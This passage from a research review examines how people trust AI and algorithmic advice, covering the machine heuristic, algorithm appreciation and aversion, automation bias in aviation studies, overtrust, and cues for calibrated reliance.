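Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments, cited in *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?*, found AI sources about as persuasive as human ones overall. An average difference near zero could mean that labels rarely matter, or that they help in some settings and hurt in others. The large effect on sales calls and the smaller effects on perceived bias suggest the second explanation.

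Subject matter alone doesn't explain much of the variation. Waddell used contentious and purely factual versions of the same news stories, and the effect of the byline didn't change. The machine's job seems to matter more. People welcomed a machine for taking a card number and, in some experiments, for writing balanced news, but not for selling to them. This fits Sundar's condition that a rule must be applicable, but the condition would only count as a prediction if researchers decided in advance which jobs suit a machine.

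Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because people have more at stake in their health than in an old assassination. They cite Lee's model to argue that people who care about a topic pay more attention to the source. Higher stakes might make the label matter more, but they don't determine which label people prefer. Sundar and Kim's participants preferred the machine even though a credit card number was at stake.

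Chatbots also differ from the machines that inspired the theory. The terminal in the 2001 experiment supposedly picked news stories, whereas a chatbot that spends three rounds attacking someone's belief appears to have a position of its own, which makes it difficult to see as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports this idea. In its experiment, people who were led to see a language model as politically biased found it less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less. This explanation works better for conversations than for news, where the AI is only a name above an article.

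Public experience of AI has also changed. The gun-regulation experiments, which found a clear reduction in perceived bias, took place just before and around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Waddell's data come from eight months later, and the recent news experiments mostly find no advantage for AI. People who have found false claims in a chatbot's answers have less reason to assume that machines are accurate. But this can't fully explain the difference, since disclosing that a sales caller was a chatbot already sharply reduced sales in 2019, and Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, found that readers rated headlines by a human as more credible than headlines by a human and an algorithm together. The studies also differ in topic, wording and participants. Repeating the 2022 experiments with the same article and bylines would show more directly whether readers have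 changed.

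## Studies of reliance: when trust in a machine becomes overtrust

In most experiments on source labels, participants rate a message. A favourable rating may be justified, so researchers can't tell from ratings alone whether the machine heuristic leads people into error. To find out, they have to observe how people use a machine's advice and compare the outcome with the right answer.

The machine heuristic is a belief, and it is easy to confuse with two other terms from this research that describe behaviour. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to advice when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it is labelled as coming from a person. Automation bias means following an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and so making errors that checking would have prevented.

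Believing that machines are objective, giving a machine's advice more weight than a person's, and failing to check for what a machine misses can each occur without the others. A film lover may believe that machines are more objective than people and still prefer a friend's recommendation, because she isn't looking for objectivity. A farmer may give a computer's weather forecast more weight than a neighbour's because it has been right for years. He needs no view about machines in general, and he makes no mistake if the forecast is good. A tired nurse may stop looking at a patient between alarms and miss a problem that the alarm fails to detect, even if she thinks the alarm is mediocre. She might have relied on a colleague's warnings just as much.

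### How much weight people give to advice

In the usual experiment, participants make an estimate, receive advice and then make a final estimate. Researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, is then advised that the answer is 60, and settles on 50 has moved 10 of a possible 20, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

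Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure to compare labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. This was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm that had processed people's guesses. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 vs. 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another (0.38 vs. 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result about strangers, and on average these researchers expected the human advice to get more weight.

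Relying on the algorithm made people more accurate here, because the advice was nearly perfect. In another of the experiments, participants favoured an algorithm over a person but still trusted it far too little. Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one person chosen at random from 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. One stranger's guess is about as good as one's own, so the best weight for it is 0.5, while the best weight for the algorithm's advice is close to 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34.

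Seventy US national security professionals with forecasting experience gave less weight to both human and algorithmic advice than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was algorithmic. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) found similar resistance in an eight-month forecasting tournament. It modelled each forecast as αx + (1 − α)m, where x is the forecaster's own view, m is the machine's forecast and 1 − α is the weight of advice. The average α was 0.86, so the machine's forecast had a weight of only 0.14. The tournament had no matching advice from humans, so we can't tell from this figure whether forecasters resisted machines in particular or advice in general.

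### After people see the machine err

The people in Logg's experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied what happens when people do see mistakes. In five studies, more than 2,300 participants predicted real outcomes, such as how well business students had done based on their application data. Before the main task, each participant saw the performance of a statistical model, a human (themselves or another participant), both or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus.

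The model was more accurate than people in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the task about students and 90–97% more in a task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even the people who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than participants who hadn't seen its results. Seeing the model err reduced confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing a human err reduced confidence in the human in only one.

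These results are consistent with Logg's. When Logg and colleagues ran Dietvorst's airline task without first showing participants any results, 66% preferred the model's forecast to their own and 88% preferred it to another participant's. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly. The machine heuristic could explain both the initial trust and its loss, since someone who expects a machine to be accurate is more easily disappointed. But neither team measured whether participants held the heuristic.

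### Errors made with an automated aid

The classic experiments on automation bias come from aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because an automated aid doesn't alert them to it, and errors of commission when they follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

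In simulated flights, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target, responded to points on a map and watched gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it didn't announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Yet on average they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They gave this estimate at the end, after they had a chance to notice failures, so they may have had a higher opinion of the aid earlier. Even so, the result suggests that people can make these errors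 without overestimating a machine.

The aid also helped. Skitka reports average scores for all 100 events and for the 88 that the aid handled correctly, and subtraction gives the rest:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in their published paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That matches the results for the aid's 12 failures but not the totals in the NASA report. An aid that worked less often, or whose failures had worse consequences, could easily have done more harm than good.

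Professionals make the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false engine-fire alert. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they said afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there, so some may not have realised that they had acted on the alert alone.

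It is hard to say how much the machine heuristic contributes to such errors. Aviation Today lists several possible causes: people save effort, work less hard when they share a task, feel less responsible for it, and treat the computer as an authority smarter than they are. Only the last resembles the heuristic. The student experiment also compared having an aid with having none, so it doesn't show whether a human assistant who gave the same prompts would have caused just as many errors.

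### What newer studies add

Older studies left it unclear when people favour algorithms and when they avoid them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection and resist it for therapy and job interviews. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a slight average aversion among consumers (d = −0.21) that varied with the label and the subject.

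This pattern fits better with Sundar's condition that a rule must be applicable to the case, because people who applied the machine heuristic to everything would not produce it. Appreciation was also stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, so a preference for AI on a questionnaire may overstate how much someone will rely on it.

In many of these studies, people might reasonably have expected the AI to be better or worse than the human. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, made the two perform identically. In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern. The same rules generated both agents' accuracy and speed. On average, participants rated how confident the robot seemed at 54 out of 100 and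 the person at 46. The difference remained when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the robot a "computer algorithm" (57 vs. 48). It was smaller in a quiz about the populations of countries (63 vs. 59), and there was no overall difference when the agents judged emotions from faces.

Colombatto and Fleming also tested whether people would take advice from a person or an algorithm. Fifty-two participants judged the images themselves, saw what the adviser had chosen, and could then change their answer. They disagreed with the adviser on 36% of trials and switched on about 30% of those. They switched significantly more often when the adviser was the algorithm.

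This is algorithm appreciation, but not clearly overtrust. The task made participants and advisers roughly equally accurate, and when two equally accurate judges disagree about two options, each is right about half the time. Switching to the algorithm more often may therefore not have made participants any less accurate. The experiment is older than its publication date suggests, since the researchers registered their plan for it in April 2023.

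Their last experiment tested what causes the effect. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both equally accurate, but participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident (59 vs. 55). A belief about accuracy can therefore produce the effect, although participants formed this belief about a particular algorithm by watching it.

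Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked such beliefs as people moved from one task to another. They had 240 Americans use a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. On each question, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The higher their estimate, the more likely they were to let the AI answer the next question.

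Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted an estimate about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Someone impressed by the AI's answers about pictures could therefore expect too much of it on grammar, and be slow to notice that it was worse at grammar.

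This slow revision can be consistent with Dietvorst's finding that people quickly lose confidence in algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues compared that loss with the confidence people lose in a human who errs, while Biswas and colleagues compared it with a mathematical ideal. People may give up on a machine sooner than on a person and still lose less confidence than the evidence warrants.

### Strong trust and overtrust

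Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, so the same degree of trust can be right for one system and excessive for another. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone would get 75 right. The user would end up with 10 errors by accepting every answer and 25 by ignoring the assistant. A user who expects about 90 correct answers and accepts them all trusts the assistant strongly but doesn't overestimate it.

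But the 10 errors remain, and the machine heuristic can't help the user find them, because it is a belief about machines in general and applies equally to all 100 answers. The user has to check individual answers, and may replace some correct answers with wrong ones. If the user corrects six errors but makes two such mistakes, the score rises to 94. With six corrections and 20 mistakes, it falls to 76, barely better than the user would score alone.

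In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) take three requirements for appropriate trust from earlier work on automation. Calibration means trust matches the system's reliability, and resolution means trust changes when reliability does. Specificity means people distinguish the parts of a system that work well from those that don't. Biswas's participants showed poor specificity when they carried expectations from one task to the next.

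Two systems that give the same number of correct answers can deserve different degrees of trust. Suppose two assistants each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first gives 12 wrong answers and responds "I don't know" eight times, while the second gives one wrong answer and responds "I don't know" 19 times. The first assistant's answers need far more checking, but a user who assumes that machines are accurate has no reason to doubt one assistant more than the other.

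### Labels, accuracy information and warnings

Based on his credit card experiment, Sundar told Penn State that identifying an automated system as a machine, with no human involved, "could actually increase trust". He warned that people who run such systems could exploit this trust, such as through phishing scams, and said that designers must not use it to extract information from unsuspecting users.

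Adding a machine label is an unreliable way to raise trust, since the label often has no effect or lowers it. It is even less useful for helping people rely on a machine appropriately, because right and wrong answers carry the same label. More trust would have helped the people who gave Logg's algorithm too little weight, but a scammer can use the same label to gain trust.

Liao and Sundar want designers to use "warranted" cues, which reflect how trustworthy a system is and which its intended users can interpret correctly. They also propose "expensive" cues, which require resources from the maker and so are harder to use for deception. By these criteria, the words "powered by AI" are a poor cue because anyone can add them for free, and an independent audit would be a better one.

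A system's track record is an obvious candidate for a warranted cue, but the evidence on it is mixed. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, feedback after every answer slowly moved people's expectations towards the AI's true accuracy. In Dietvorst's studies, similar feedback drove people away from the better forecaster and lowered their expected earnings. Colombatto and Fleming's last experiment suggests that a track record can keep shaping people's impressions after it has stopped being accurate, which matters for AI products that change with every update.

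General warnings have done little to reduce overtrust. The students in Skitka's study knew that the aid could fail and usually followed its wrong instructions anyway. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

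Like the belief that machines are accurate, a warning that a system sometimes errs applies to every answer alike, so it doesn't show people which answers to check. A cue that varied from one answer to the next, such as a well-founded statement of how certain the model is, could help them do that. Biswas and colleagues suggest reliability indicators for each type of task, but their experiment didn't test any. Good information may not be enough, since Liao and Sundar cite evidence that even technically sound explanations of an AI's output can lead to overtrust. Counting how many wrong answers people accept and how many right ones they reject is a better test of a cue than measuring reported trust, which can rise even when people make more errors of either kind.
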